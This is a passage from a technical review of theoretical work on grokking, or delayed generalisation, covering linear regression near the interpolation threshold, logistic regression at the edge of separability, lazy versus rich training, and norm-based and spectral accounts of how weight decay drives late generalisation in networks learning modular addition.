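- *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) analyses linear random features trained on small random batches and compares them with the ridge solution.
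- Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, prove that noise in output directions that training never fits cannot affect new predictions. With ReLU features and small λ, training eventually fits every output direction almost completely, so this result does not limit the harm from noise in the final model.
- Amir (2026), in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, proves arbitrarily long delays in a model with two directions and fixed features, but not for noisy random features.

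No complete proof of grokking for noisy random features appears to have been published by December 2026. A proof for very large models may be feasible, since the model still fits quickly and forgets slowly when the labels are noisy, and Mei and Montanari's theorem gives the final loss. In their scaling, λ and the fitted eigenvalues both shrink like 1/d, so the ratio of the fast rate to the slow one stays fixed as the model grows, and choosing a smaller constant in λ makes this ratio as large as desired. The proof would have to set the threshold c between the final loss and the plateau, because noise and the part of the target that the model cannot express keep the final loss above zero.

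## Linear models that generalise late without weight decay

A linear model with fewer independent features than training examples usually has no unseen directions, so weight decay has no hidden starting weights to remove. The model can still fit its training data long before it predicts well on new data, because it learns some of the fitted directions very slowly.

### Slow directions near the interpolation threshold

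Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, analysed linear regression on independent standard normal inputs, with noise-free labels from a random linear function. Their results depend mainly on the ratio r = d/n, where d is the input dimension and n is the number of examples. The model can fit any set of labels exactly once r reaches 1, the interpolation threshold.

They train by gradient flow without weight decay. Their training loss omits the factor of one half, which doubles the gradient. If Dⱼ is the initial error along an eigenvector of the sample covariance with eigenvalue hⱼ, the losses at time t are

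training loss = Σⱼ hⱼDⱼ² e^(−4ηhⱼt) and population loss = Σⱼ Dⱼ² e^(−4ηhⱼt).

Each direction's contribution falls at the same rate in both losses, but the training loss multiplies it by hⱼ. If the training inputs barely vary along some direction, a large error there hardly affects the training loss, but it raises the loss on new inputs as much as an equal error in any other direction.

After a long time, only the directions with eigenvalues close to h_min still contribute. The population loss is then about 1/h_min times the training loss, and both fall like e^(−4ηh_min t). The population loss therefore reaches any given low level later than the training loss does, by a time ln(1/h_min)/(4ηh_min). The Marchenko–Pastur law gives h_min = (1 − √r)², so the delay is

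ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²).

With their learning rate of 0.01, the delay is about 41 steps at r = 0.1, 716 at r = 0.5, 56,400 at r = 0.9 and 10.5 million at r = 0.99. Near the threshold, halving the distance 1 − r more than quadruples the delay.

The formula holds only for a very strict threshold. In the experiments, d was 1,000 and a prediction counted as correct if its squared error was below 0.001, so accuracy reaches 95 per cent when the loss falls to 0.00025. At r = 0.9, the late-time loss formulas give about 2,400 steps for training accuracy to reach this level and 22,900 for test accuracy. The delay is about 20,500 steps, little more than a third of what the formula predicts, because directions other than the slowest still contribute to the training loss when it crosses the threshold. For the same reason, the delay at a fixed threshold is finite at r = 1, where it is about 127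 million steps in the limit of infinite size. It grows without limit only as r approaches about 1.00025, above which the loss never falls to 0.00025.

When r is above 1, some directions are missing from the training data, and a fraction 1 − 1/r of the initial population loss remains however long training continues. At r = 1.5, the loss levels off at a third of its starting value and test accuracy at about 4 per cent.

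Starting the weights at zero prevents the delay that weight decay controls, but it hardly affects the delay that occurs without weight decay. Levi and colleagues show that rescaling the starting weights only multiplies the training and generalisation losses by a constant. With a zero start, the remaining error along the slow directions is the part of the target the model has not yet learned, so the model is still learning in the late phase.

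The two loss formulas are exact for gradient flow, but the rest of the analysis is approximate. Levi and colleagues give every eigenvector the same share of the initial error, use the Marchenko–Pastur law for a finite dataset and expand for late times. The predicted loss curves match their experiments at r = 0.1, 0.9 and 1.5 without any fitted parameters. Xu and colleagues correctly call the analysis non-rigorous, but wrongly say that it omits weight decay, which it covers in a separate section. Above r = 1, some of the error is permanent without weight decay. Weight decay removes the part that comes from the starting weights, which is half of the permanent error in Levi and colleagues' setup. The other half remains because the data contain no information about the target along the unseen directions. Below r = 1, weight decay is mainly harmful because it shifts the final weights away from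 the target. For small weight decay, the final population loss is then about 1/(1 − r)² times the final training loss, or 100 times at r = 0.9. With a weight decay of 0.01 at r = 0.9, the final population loss is about 0.004, so test accuracy never reaches 95 per cent.

### Does the accuracy measure create the jump?

In this model, accuracy depends only on the loss, L. If a prediction counts as correct when its squared error is below ε, accuracy is erf(√(ε/2L)), where erf is the error function. Accuracy stays low while L is far above ε and rises steeply as L approaches ε, although nothing special happens to the weights at that point. Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this setting "is an artifact of the definition of accuracy" and not a change from memorisation to understanding.

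They also varied the number of outputs, and at r = 0.9 the delay was longest with about 50. With very many outputs, their formula puts both accuracies near 100 per cent soon after the start, so the delay disappears, though the population loss still lags behind the training loss.

Xu and colleagues partly accept this criticism, since they also attribute the plateau largely to the accuracy measure. But their theorem is about the loss itself, so a smooth fall in loss that comes very late still counts as grokking under their definition.

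The criticism has more force against the model near the interpolation threshold. At r = 0.9, when training accuracy reaches 95 per cent, the population loss has already fallen from 1 to about 0.022, but test accuracy is still only about 17 per cent because the accuracy threshold is so strict. In the earlier run with a zero target and 10,000 features, the delay is visible without any accuracy measure, since the population loss was still about 0.986 of its initial value when the training loss reached its threshold.

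### A weak feature learned through a product of two weights

Gning and Dohmatob study a delay that comes from learning one useful feature slowly. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One input, the core feature, equals gy for a small number g, so it determines the label exactly but is weak. The other d inputs are standard normal variables that contain no information about the label. They call these nuisance features. The model is

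f(x) = uv · gy + w·z,

where z is the vector of nuisance features and training adjusts u, v and w. This function is linear in its inputs, but the coefficient of the core feature is a product of two weights. Let k = guv be the core feature's contribution, so that f(x) = ky + w·z. Perfect predictions require k = 1 and w = 0.

The nuisance features are useless on new data but can fit most of the training labels by chance. With r = d/n = 0.9, they alone give about 99.9 per cent training accuracy, while test accuracy stays near 50 per cent if k is small. The small remaining training error then causes the model to learn the core feature.

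This learning starts slowly because the gradient for u is proportional to v, and the gradient for v is proportional to u. If they start equal, k grows in proportion to its own size. Once the nuisance weights have adjusted to the current value of k, it approximately follows a logistic equation,

dk/dt = k(1 − β − k)/ℓ, with ℓ = 1/(2g(1 − r)) and β = λ/(g(1 − r)).

The solution grows exponentially at first and levels off at 1 − β, or decays to zero if β is at least 1. Starting from k₀, the time to reach a level δ below 1 − β is

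(ℓ/(1 − β)) · ln( (1 − β − k₀)δ / (k₀(1 − β − δ)) ).

For small k₀ this grows like ln(1/k₀), so larger starting weights on the core feature shorten the delay. In the random-feature models above, larger starting weights lengthened it.

Test accuracy depends on the ratio of k to the length of w. Once w has adjusted, its length is about (1 − k)√(r/(1 − r)), so at r = 0.9 a test accuracy of 95 per cent requires k ≈ 0.83. One set of runs used n = 400, d = 360 and g = 0.01, which makes ℓ = 500. If k₀ is 0.01, the formula gives a time to reach 95 per cent of about 3,100 without weight decay and 3,900 with λ = 0.0001. Above λ ≈ 0.00017, k levels off below 0.83 and the model never reaches 95 per cent. A run with λ = 0.001 failed in this way. With a core feature ten times as strong, the model succeeded at every λ shown.

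Raising the weight decay therefore lengthens this delay and can prevent generalisation, whereas in an over-parameterised random-feature model it shortens the delay. Gning and Dohmatob explain the harm by rewriting the penalty on u and v as (λ/g)|k|. A weak feature needs large weights to affect the prediction, so weight decay penalises it heavily.

Their main theorem divides the outcomes into four cases. In the table, δ is the value of k needed for the chosen test accuracy.

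| Ratio r | Weight decay | Limit of k | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed below 1 | β < 1 − δ | 1 − β | Reaches the target after a time of order ℓ |
| Fixed below 1 | β > 1 − δ | 1 − β, or 0 if β ≥ 1 | Never reaches the target |
| Approaching 1 from below | Weak | 1 | Reaches the target after a time of order ℓ ln(1/(1 − r)) |
| Approaching 1 from below | Strong | 1 | Never reaches the target |

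As r approaches 1, the limit of β√(r/(1 − r)) determines whether weight decay is weak or strong. The dividing value is about 0.61 for a target of 95 per cent. In the last row of the table, the model learns the core feature almost completely but still misses the target, because the nuisance weights needed to fit the remaining part of the labels become so large near r = 1 that they spoil the predictions. Even when decay is weak, these weights add a delay of about ½ℓ ln(1/(1 − r)) after k has passed any fixed level. With 400 examples and 395 nuisance features, k has to reach 0.94 instead of 0.83.

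If d exceeds n, the nuisance features can fit every label exactly. This leaves no training error to drive learning of the core feature, so test accuracy stays near chance.

Gning and Dohmatob prove these results for gradient flow with u and v equal at the start. They hold with probability tending to one as n grows, if g is much smaller than 1 − r. Near r = 1, g must also be much smaller than (1 − r)². The logistic equation and the times are exact only in the limit and approximate for a given dataset, but the times measured in the runs with 400 examples agree with them.

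### Classification at the edge of separability

*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2024) finds a similar threshold in logistic regression, a linear classifier. Two classes have their centres at +μ and −μ along one axis, and the examples vary randomly in d other directions. Reversing the signs of all the inputs in one class gives every example the same label and turns the informative coordinate into a constant, which acts as a bias term. The inputs x are then normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the correct label is always −1. The model computes w·x + b and predicts −1 when the result is negative.

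The right solution is to make b very negative compared with the random part w·x. Test accuracy is Φ(−b/(σ‖w‖)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. But the model can also fit the training set by adjusting w, if all the examples lie on one side of some plane through the origin. Beck and colleagues call such a training set separable from the origin and prove that this property decides the final outcome:

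- If the set is not separable, w converges to a finite limit while b goes to minus infinity, so test accuracy tends to 100 per cent.
- If the set is separable with margin M, w and b both grow without limit, and test accuracy tends to Φ(1/(σM)), which is below 100 per cent.

Wendel's 1962 theorem gives the probability that a random set is separable. With 400 examples, this probability is about 2 per cent for d = 180, exactly 50 per cent for d = 200 and about 98 per cent for d = 220. For large datasets, it rises sharply from near 0 to near 1 around d/n = ½.

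The proof replaces cross-entropy loss with an exponential loss, which behaves the same way late in training. The gradients for w and b then share the factor e^b, so the bias changes how fast w moves but not its path. Without a bias, a non-separable set makes the loss grow without limit in every direction, so w settles at a finite point.

Just below the threshold, that point is very far from the origin. If σ is large, w gets close to it before b has changed much, and the model fits most training examples mainly through w. To reach a test accuracy of 90 per cent, b must then fall to about −1.28σ‖w‖. Because b changes only logarithmically with time, the time needed grows exponentially with σ‖w‖.

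Beck and colleagues calculate a delay only in a simplified model with two training points on a line. They assume that w is at its limit from the start and find that the population loss takes about 2exp(½ ln²(1 − 2r)) times as long as the training loss to reach the same low level, again with r = d/n. This factor is about 28 at r = 0.45 and 4,200 at r = 0.49. It grows faster than any fixed power of 1/(1 − 2r).

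They prove the final outcomes for the full model but do not bound the delay. They also prove that ‖w‖ must be large for a training set that is close to separable, but do not derive how close to separable a random set is for a given r. The evidence for a long delay near r = ½ comes from simulations, such as runs with 40,000 examples and σ = 5. Test accuracy rose from the beginning in those runs, unlike in the 2022 experiments. It stayed near chance at first only when they used the Adam optimiser at r = 0.495.

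Perfect test accuracy also depends on the assumption that the two classes have no spread along the informative axis, which the reduction to a single label requires. In simulations with μ = 0.2, a spread of 0.01 made little difference. With a spread of 0.05 or 0.1, generalisation was still delayed, but the final accuracy stayed below 100 per cent and the test loss eventually rose.

Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking generally occurs near critical points, where the final outcome of training changes abruptly, and compare it to critical slowing down in physics. Their threshold at r = ½ and the regression threshold at r = 1 both fit the conjecture. But the random-feature models in earlier sections grokked with up to 100 times as many features as examples, so the number of features need not be close to such a threshold. Those models are near a critical point only in the sense that λ is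 close to zero, the value at which generalisation fails completely. Read this broadly, the conjecture explains much less, because any delay that grows without limit as a setting approaches some value suggests that generalisation fails at that value.

### A bias that shifts the decision boundary

A linear classifier can also generalise late when its training set has a fixed margin and is not close to a threshold. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, assume that the separator with the largest margin passes through the origin, so that the best bias is zero. They train weights w and a bias b by gradient descent on an exponential loss, without weight decay. The bias changes at each step by

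η(A₊e^(−b) − A₋e^b),

where A₊ is the sum of e^(−w·x) over the positive examples and A₋ is the sum of e^(w·x) over the negative ones. This pulls b toward ½ ln(A₊/A₋).

Early in training, all the examples contribute to these sums. If the classes are the same size, the sums are about equal and b stays near zero. Later, the exponential loss makes the support vectors, the examples closest to the boundary, dominate both sums. If one class has more support vectors than the other, b moves away from zero and test accuracy falls somewhat. The boundary lies |b|/‖w‖ from the origin, so it eventually moves back as ‖w‖ grows, but slowly, because ‖w‖ grows only logarithmically with time.

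Vedantam and colleagues prove that the bias b converges to a value set by the support vectors, and they bound how fast the other examples lose influence. Their account of the early phase is heuristic. For four datasets with different numbers of support vectors in each class, the theory predicts final biases of 0.144, 0.092, 0.049 and 0. The measured values were about 0.14, 0.085, 0.045 and 0.

They also prove a lower bound on the generalisation time that is exponential in the size of the final bias, but it is too weak to be very informative about their own runs. The bound is at most e^|b|, where b is the final bias. With |b| = 0.144, that is less than 1.2 steps, whereas recovery took about a million passes through the data in the experiments with unequal numbers of support vectors. Vedantam and colleagues call the bound conservative and note that ‖w‖ was still of order one at the end of the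 runs, so the weights had not reached the lengths that the late-time theory describes.

The delay also depends heavily on the test set. In two dimensions, with inputs between −5 and 5, accuracy on ordinary test data reached 100 per cent within about 100 passes. The long delay appeared only on test points within 0.01 of the true boundary, where accuracy fell to 50 per cent before recovering. Vedantam and colleagues contrast their result with that of Levi and colleagues, who applied a threshold to a regression loss, because theirs concerns classification accuracy itself. However, their delay depends on the choice of test points, and they say that they "do not observe grokking in its usual form". When they trained a deep network to distinguish handwritten fours from nines, the output bias followed the support vectors as predicted, but ordinary test accuracy stayed near 100 per cent.

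## Networks whose features are also trained

The proof by Xu and colleagues needs features that stay fixed during training. In the 2022 experiments, every layer was trained, so the features changed too. Whether the proof explains grokking in such networks depends on how far the features move before the network generalises, and on whether that movement causes it to generalise.

### The lazy and rich regimes

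Close to its starting weights θ₀, a smooth network is approximately linear in its weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)·∇f(x; θ₀).

In lazy training, the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights stays close to its initial value, ∇f(x; θ₀), which acts as a fixed feature vector with one entry per weight. The inner products between the gradient features of different examples form the neural tangent kernel, which stays nearly constant in this regime. In rich training, the gradient features change and adapt to the task. Large starting weights and very wide layers favour the lazy regime, where a network fits its training data quickly but often predicts badly on new data.

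A lazy network resembles the random-feature model of Theorem 4.2, but weight decay eventually pushes it out of the lazy regime. After 1/(ηλ) steps, decay alone shrinks the weights to about 37 per cent of their initial size and, in a two-layer network without biases, the kernel to about 14 per cent. The linear approximation therefore breaks down on the same time scale as generalisation in a fixed-feature model. Xu and colleagues cite a related result by Lauditi and co-authors (2025), in which weight decay can erase a wide network's initial kernel and leave only a part that depends on the data. They say it is unclear whether this change can cause grokking.

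### What the earlier proofs cover

Several theoretical papers attribute grokking to a switch from lazy to rich training. Lyu and co-authors (2024) proved that this switch happens sharply in homogeneous networks, where multiplying every weight by s multiplies the output by a fixed power of s. Their theorem applies in the limit where the starting weights grow without bound as the weight decay λ goes to zero. The weights end near a KKT point, which satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest-norm weights that fit the data but may not have the smallest norm.

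Mohamadi and co-authors (2024) studied modular addition in two-layer networks with squared activations and a penalty on the largest weight. They showed that kernel-like training needs many examples, whereas solutions with bounded weights generalise from fewer. Notsawo and co-authors (2025) studied a general loss with a general regulariser and found that training first reduces the loss, then reduces the regulariser over a phase of order 1/(ηλ) steps.

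*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) gives the most general description of the slow phase, using gradient flow with vanishing weight decay. The table compares these results, and the 2024 result on XOR clusters, with the three parts of a complete proof. Every row except the one on Boursier and colleagues relies on later papers' accounts, mainly that of Xu and colleagues.

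| Result | Fits early | Bad predictions persist | Predicts well in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and co-authors | Yes, near the kernel solution | Not in general | Not in general |
| Xu, Wang and co-authors (XOR clusters) | Yes, after one step | Only at that step | Yes |
| Mohamadi and co-authors | Yes, in the kernel phase | While training stays kernel-like | Only if training reaches a small-norm solution |
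| Boursier and colleagues | Yes, if training without decay reaches zero loss | No | No |
| Notsawo and co-authors | Yes | No complete guarantee | No complete guarantee |

### Drifting along the solutions

In a fixed-feature model, the weight vectors that fit the data form a flat space, and weight decay moves the weights through it in a straight line. In a network the solutions usually form a curved surface. Boursier and colleagues prove that when λ is very small, the weights first follow the path they would take without weight decay until they reach this surface. They then move along it according to

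dθ/ds = −P(θ)θ, with s = ηλ × the number of steps,

where P(θ) is the projection onto the directions in which the surface runs at θ. These are the network's unseen directions, and they now change as the weights move. If the surface is flat, P is constant and the equation reduces to the exponential decay of the unseen weights.

The theorem assumes a smooth loss, a training path that stays bounded without weight decay, and a surface of local minima with the loss curving upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction off it. It holds in the limit λ → 0 and gives no error bound for a particular λ. It excludes classification problems in which the network separates the classes perfectly, because the weights then grow without bound. The linear models near the interpolation threshold show that grokking can occur in regression without weight decay, although Boursier and colleagues write that,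 as far as they know, it cannot.

Their matrix completion example shows the effect a curved surface can have. They generated a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3, revealed half of its entries, and fitted those entries with a product UVᵀ of two 20-by-10 matrices, using λ = 0.001. The training loss fell almost to zero by time 1, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. From about time 100, all but three of the product's singular values decayed towards zero, and by about time 10,000 the product matched the true matrix, including the hidden entries.

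A fixed-feature model in which each of the 400 entries is a separate weight would also fit the visible entries quickly. Weight decay would act on the hidden entries over the same slow time scale, 1/(ηλ) steps, but it would bring them all to zero because nothing in the model connects one entry with another. The factored model recovers the hidden entries because shrinking U and V favours matrices of low rank. Boursier and colleagues do not make this comparison.

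### Two trained layers and a zero target

To test their predictions, Xu and colleagues trained both layers of a two-layer ReLU network on a target that is zero everywhere. The network had 1,000 hidden units and 50-dimensional inputs, with n = 50, η = 0.0001 and, by default, λ = 0.05. It fitted the training data early and generalised late. When they varied λ, n, the width and the initialisation scale, the fitting and generalisation times changed in qualitatively the same way as in ridge regression.

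The researchers could not prove that the network predicts badly, even when only the hidden layer trains. The standard analysis of wide networks shows that each hidden unit stays close to its starting weights. This does not guarantee bad predictions, because small changes in many units could add up and bring the network's output close to zero for every input.

The rest of the problem is easier than this suggests. The following argument is not in their paper. Multiplying all the weights of this network by s multiplies its output by s², and this implies that under gradient flow with a zero target

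d‖θ‖²/dt = −8Lₙ(θ) − 2λ‖θ‖².

The weights therefore shrink to zero from any initialisation, and the population loss eventually vanishes. In the slow phase, once the outputs on the training inputs are zero, the gradient of the training loss is also zero, so each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ. The training outputs stay at zero, and the population loss is multiplied by (1 − ηλ)⁴ at each step. At the default settings, a population loss of 0.25 at the time of fitting would take about 161,000 steps to fall to 0.01. It remains to be proved that the population loss is still large when the network has fitted the data.

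According to this calculation, the network's function shrinks during the slow phase without changing shape, and no hidden unit changes direction. Because the target is zero, the network can generalise without learning new features, so its agreement with the fixed-feature bounds is only weak evidence about tasks that require new features.

### The norm-separation delay law

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) makes a stronger claim, a two-sided bound on the delay in networks trained on tasks such as modular addition:

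delay = Θ( (1/γ) · ln(V_mem/V_post) ).

V_mem is the squared length of the weights when the network has memorised the data, V_post is their squared length after generalisation, and γ is the rate at which the squared length shrinks. The symbol Θ means that the delay lies between two constant multiples of the expression. The reasoning starts from a point that fits the data exactly. The gradient of the training loss is zero there, so only weight decay moves the weights, and the paper takes the delay to be the time their squared length needs to fall from V_mem to V_post. (The theorem that supplies the upper bound prints its inequality the wrong way round.)

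The argument rests on four main assumptions:

- The network is approximately linear in its weights near the solutions.
- The learning rate is at most λ/L, where L is the largest curvature of the training loss.
- Training reaches a long weight vector that fits the data before weight decay can prevent it.
- The loss on new data stays high as long as the squared length exceeds V_post by a fixed amount.

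The third assumption ensures that the network fits the training data early, and the fourth ensures that its predictions on new data stay bad after that. The paper also assumes that the short solution generalises. It therefore assumes that the network groks, and derives only how long the weights take to shrink.

The earlier example with two features shows why the norm alone cannot determine the delay. The squared length of the weights falls from about 20 after fitting to 2, whether the true weights are (1, 1) or (2, 0), because the training path is the same. With γ = ηλ, the formula gives about 23,000 steps in both cases. If the true weights are (1, 1), the population loss is still about 0.18 at that point and reaches 0.01 at about step 37,500. Reaching a stricter threshold would take longer, but the formula does not include a threshold. If the true weights are (2, 0), the final model has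 a loss of 2 and never generalises.

The condition on the learning rate is also restrictive. In the same example L is 2, so η could be at most 0.0005 instead of 0.1. In general, the condition makes 1/(ηλ) at least L/λ², so the delay grows much faster than 1/λ as λ shrinks.

### How well the norm predicts the delay

The paper's evidence consists of 293 runs, mostly of one-layer transformers trained on modular addition with AdamW. In ten runs modulo 97, generalisation came an average of 1,000 steps after memorisation, compared with the 1,251 steps predicted by the formula using the measured shrinkage rate. Across seven moduli, the measured and predicted delays had a correlation of 0.91.

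Individual settings have less regular effects. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 shortened the average delay about 12-fold, whereas the measured norms imply a factor of about 8.5. Lowering the learning rate η 20-fold, from 0.002 to 0.0001, raised the average time to generalise 119-fold, from 840 to 100,350 steps. The paper reports a good straight-line fit between this time and 1/η, but the line has a large negative intercept, so the two are not proportional.

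With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, ordinary stochastic gradient descent shrank the weights almost to zero before the network could fit the data. The paper concludes that grokking needs an optimiser such as AdamW, which lets the network memorise the data despite strong decay. That conclusion holds only for those settings, since *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* reports many runs that grokked with plain gradient descent at a much smaller λ.

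In their follow-up paper, *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) weaken their original claim about AdamW. They accept that AdamW violates the small-gradient assumption behind the contraction proof, so they measure the contraction rate instead of deriving it. In one-layer transformers, the squared length shrinks at about 0.48ηλ per step, whereas the earlier paper measured 1.41ηλ and gave ηλ as a lower limit. Part of the difference comes from the fitting method, because the earlier fit allowed the squared length to level off above zero and the later one did not.

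With two constants calibrated on one combination of settings, the formula predicted delays spanning a 41-fold range in 26 other runs, with an average error of 17.7 per cent. The formula is a useful empirical rule, but it does not explain why a network generalises at a particular norm.

In six runs, Truong and colleagues also froze the weight norm or removed weight decay at the moment of memorisation. None of these runs grokked, while all three ordinary runs did. They argue that a falling norm is necessary but not sufficient, because the weight vector also has to turn. It turned by about 48 degrees before generalisation in the ordinary runs, but by only about 12 degrees in the altered ones.

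The interventions are good evidence that weight decay drives the late phase in this setting. The rotation does not show that the network learned new features, because a weight vector can also rotate when the features are fixed. In the two-feature example, it turns by about 70 degrees between fitting the data and reaching (1, 1).

### How weight decay can create features

The ridge solution leaves a fraction λ/(h + λ) of the target unlearned along a direction with eigenvalue h. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* starts from the corresponding result for homogeneous networks. For outputs that scale with the power D of the weights, and a kernel that stays constant during the initial fit, the unlearned fraction is

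Dλ/(Λ + Dλ),

where Λ is the kernel's eigenvalue for that part of the target. The network leaves the largest fraction unlearned where its current features are weakest.

In a fixed-feature model this small error has no further effect. In a network, the error also produces a gradient that changes the features. For modular addition, the natural parts of the target are waves of different frequencies around the cycle of numbers. The paper follows a single wave with target size y and kernel strength Λ in a two-layer network. After the initial fit, the strength changes as

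dΛ/dt = 2λ( ay/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ ),

where a measures how strongly the remaining error increases Λ. The first term strengthens the feature, while the second is ordinary decay. Both contain the factor λ, because a smaller weight decay leaves a smaller error as well as shrinking the features more slowly. When λ is much smaller than Λ, the equation becomes

d(Λ²)/dt = 4λ(ay − Λ²),

so Λ² approaches its final value exponentially at a rate of 4λ. New features thus grow over 1/(ηλ) steps, just as unseen weights decay over 1/(ηλ) steps in a fixed-feature model.

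The formula for the unlearned fraction is a theorem, but the growth equation is an approximation. It assumes that the wave barely interacts with other parts of the kernel and that a is positive and nearly constant, and neither assumption follows from the network's structure. To predict when the network generalises, the paper adds a threshold for Λ that stands for a chosen accuracy on new data. It therefore does not prove that predictions stay bad until Λ reaches this threshold, or that they become good afterwards.

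Tian (2025) derives a similar mechanism in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*. The output layer first fits the labels using the random hidden features. The gradient that reaches the hidden layer then settles at a value proportional to λ when λ is small, and it carries information about the labels. For modular addition with squared activations, this gradient moves each hidden unit towards a wave of a single frequency. The gradient vanishes as the width goes to infinity, so an infinitely wide network learns no features this way. With 2,048 hidden units and 40 per cent of the addition table modulo 71, networks grokked with λ = 0.0002 but not with λ = 0.

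Tian also found that starting the output layer at zero speeds up feature learning, in some deeper networks from about 1,000 passes through the data to about 100. Tian attributes this to the hidden layer getting a cleaner signal from the beginning. But a zero start also removes the delay in a fixed-feature model, so the speed-up fits both accounts.

### Tests of the spectral theory

To test the predicted time scale, *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* trained 7,560 two-layer networks on addition modulo 23, one for each combination of 84 learning rates η and 90 weight-decay strengths λ. Among the runs that grokked, the step at which held-out accuracy first reached 10 per cent was roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ). A grid of 1,890 small transformers gave the same scaling for the step at which accuracy reached 80 per cent, although transformers are not homogeneous. Each grid used a single random seed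 and a single split of the data.

The theory also predicts which settings allow a network to generalise within 24,000 steps. The predicted boundary matches the observed one well, but the fit has four free parameters, and their values are hard to reconcile with the idea of a growing feature. They imply that Λ grows by only about 0.03 per cent between fitting and generalising, and that it changes about 25 times more slowly than the equation predicts. The paper treats these parameters as effective values and does not claim to have measured how much Λ grows.

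Direct measurements of the kernel are more convincing. In a network learning addition modulo 97, wave patterns in the kernel strengthened between steps 3,000 and 20,000. For much of that time, training accuracy had already levelled off.

The researchers also trained 40 pairs of networks with identical data and starting weights. For the first 3,000 steps, a penalty pushed one network in each pair towards the kernel of a trained teacher network. After that, both trained on the same objective. Held-out accuracy reached 50 per cent after about 13,500 steps with the early penalty and 20,200 without it. Better features early in training therefore probably shorten the delay, but the researchers recorded only accuracy and squared error, so they cannot rule out that the penalty also made the weights smaller.

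### The same clock, different learning

The 1/(ηλ) scaling and the runs in which removing weight decay prevented grokking support the idea that grokking with weight decay is a single mechanism in both kinds of model. The scaling is weak evidence, though, because once the training error is nearly gone, almost any process that depends on weight decay will take a time of order 1/(ηλ). *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* states that this scaling alone cannot distinguish feature learning from a model with fixed features.

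The other reading is that fixed features leave out what matters in modular addition, and a short calculation supports it. Suppose the input one-hot encodes each of the two numbers in its own block, and the network has one output for each possible answer. With very many random features and Gaussian inner weights, the kernel depends only on how many numbers two inputs share in the same position. A held-out pair shares at most one number with any training pair. The minimum-norm interpolator's score for each answer on a held-out pair is therefore a constant plus one term from the pair's row of the addition table and one from its column.

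Suppose the entry 5 + 7 = 12 modulo 97 is held out. The answer 12 appears nowhere else in row 5 or column 7, so no training example in that row or column supports it, while many support wrong answers. The correct answer therefore gets one of the lowest scores, and accuracy on held-out entries is close to zero, worse than guessing. If the features stayed fixed, weight decay would slowly bring the network to a solution that fits the training entries and fails on the others. The early kernel of a very wide two-layer network has the same symmetry, so such a network must change its features to generalise.

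Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* reports that Kumar and co-authors (2024) could produce or remove grokking by adjusting how lazy a network was, and that Mallinar and co-authors (2025) saw grokking in recursive feature machines, which learn features without ordinary gradient descent. In these machines, features suited to modular arithmetic appeared after the training loss had vanished. According to Xu and colleagues, Gromov (2023) found grokking on modular arithmetic without any regularisation and attributed it to feature learning. In Kim's run on addition modulo 17, the delay scaled as predicted, but the unseen part of the weights shrank too slowly to account for the improvement.

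For modular addition, the fixed-feature theory therefore gives a plausible time scale when weight decay drives the late phase, but it does not explain why the final network predicts well. The explanation has to come from the features the network learns, and no proof yet covers the whole path from memorisation, through the learning of those features, to good predictions.

Xu and colleagues also cite Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), who argue that grokking and other surprising effects in deep learning may appear only in very specific situations, which limits their practical relevance. In the runs behind the norm-separation law, grokking did appear only under certain conditions. With η = 0.001 on addition modulo 97, all seeds grokked for λ between 0.1 and 1, but none did at λ = 5, or within 15,000 steps at λ = 0.01 or below. On sparse parity, where the answer depends on only three of the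 input bits, all 15 networks generalised no later than they memorised.
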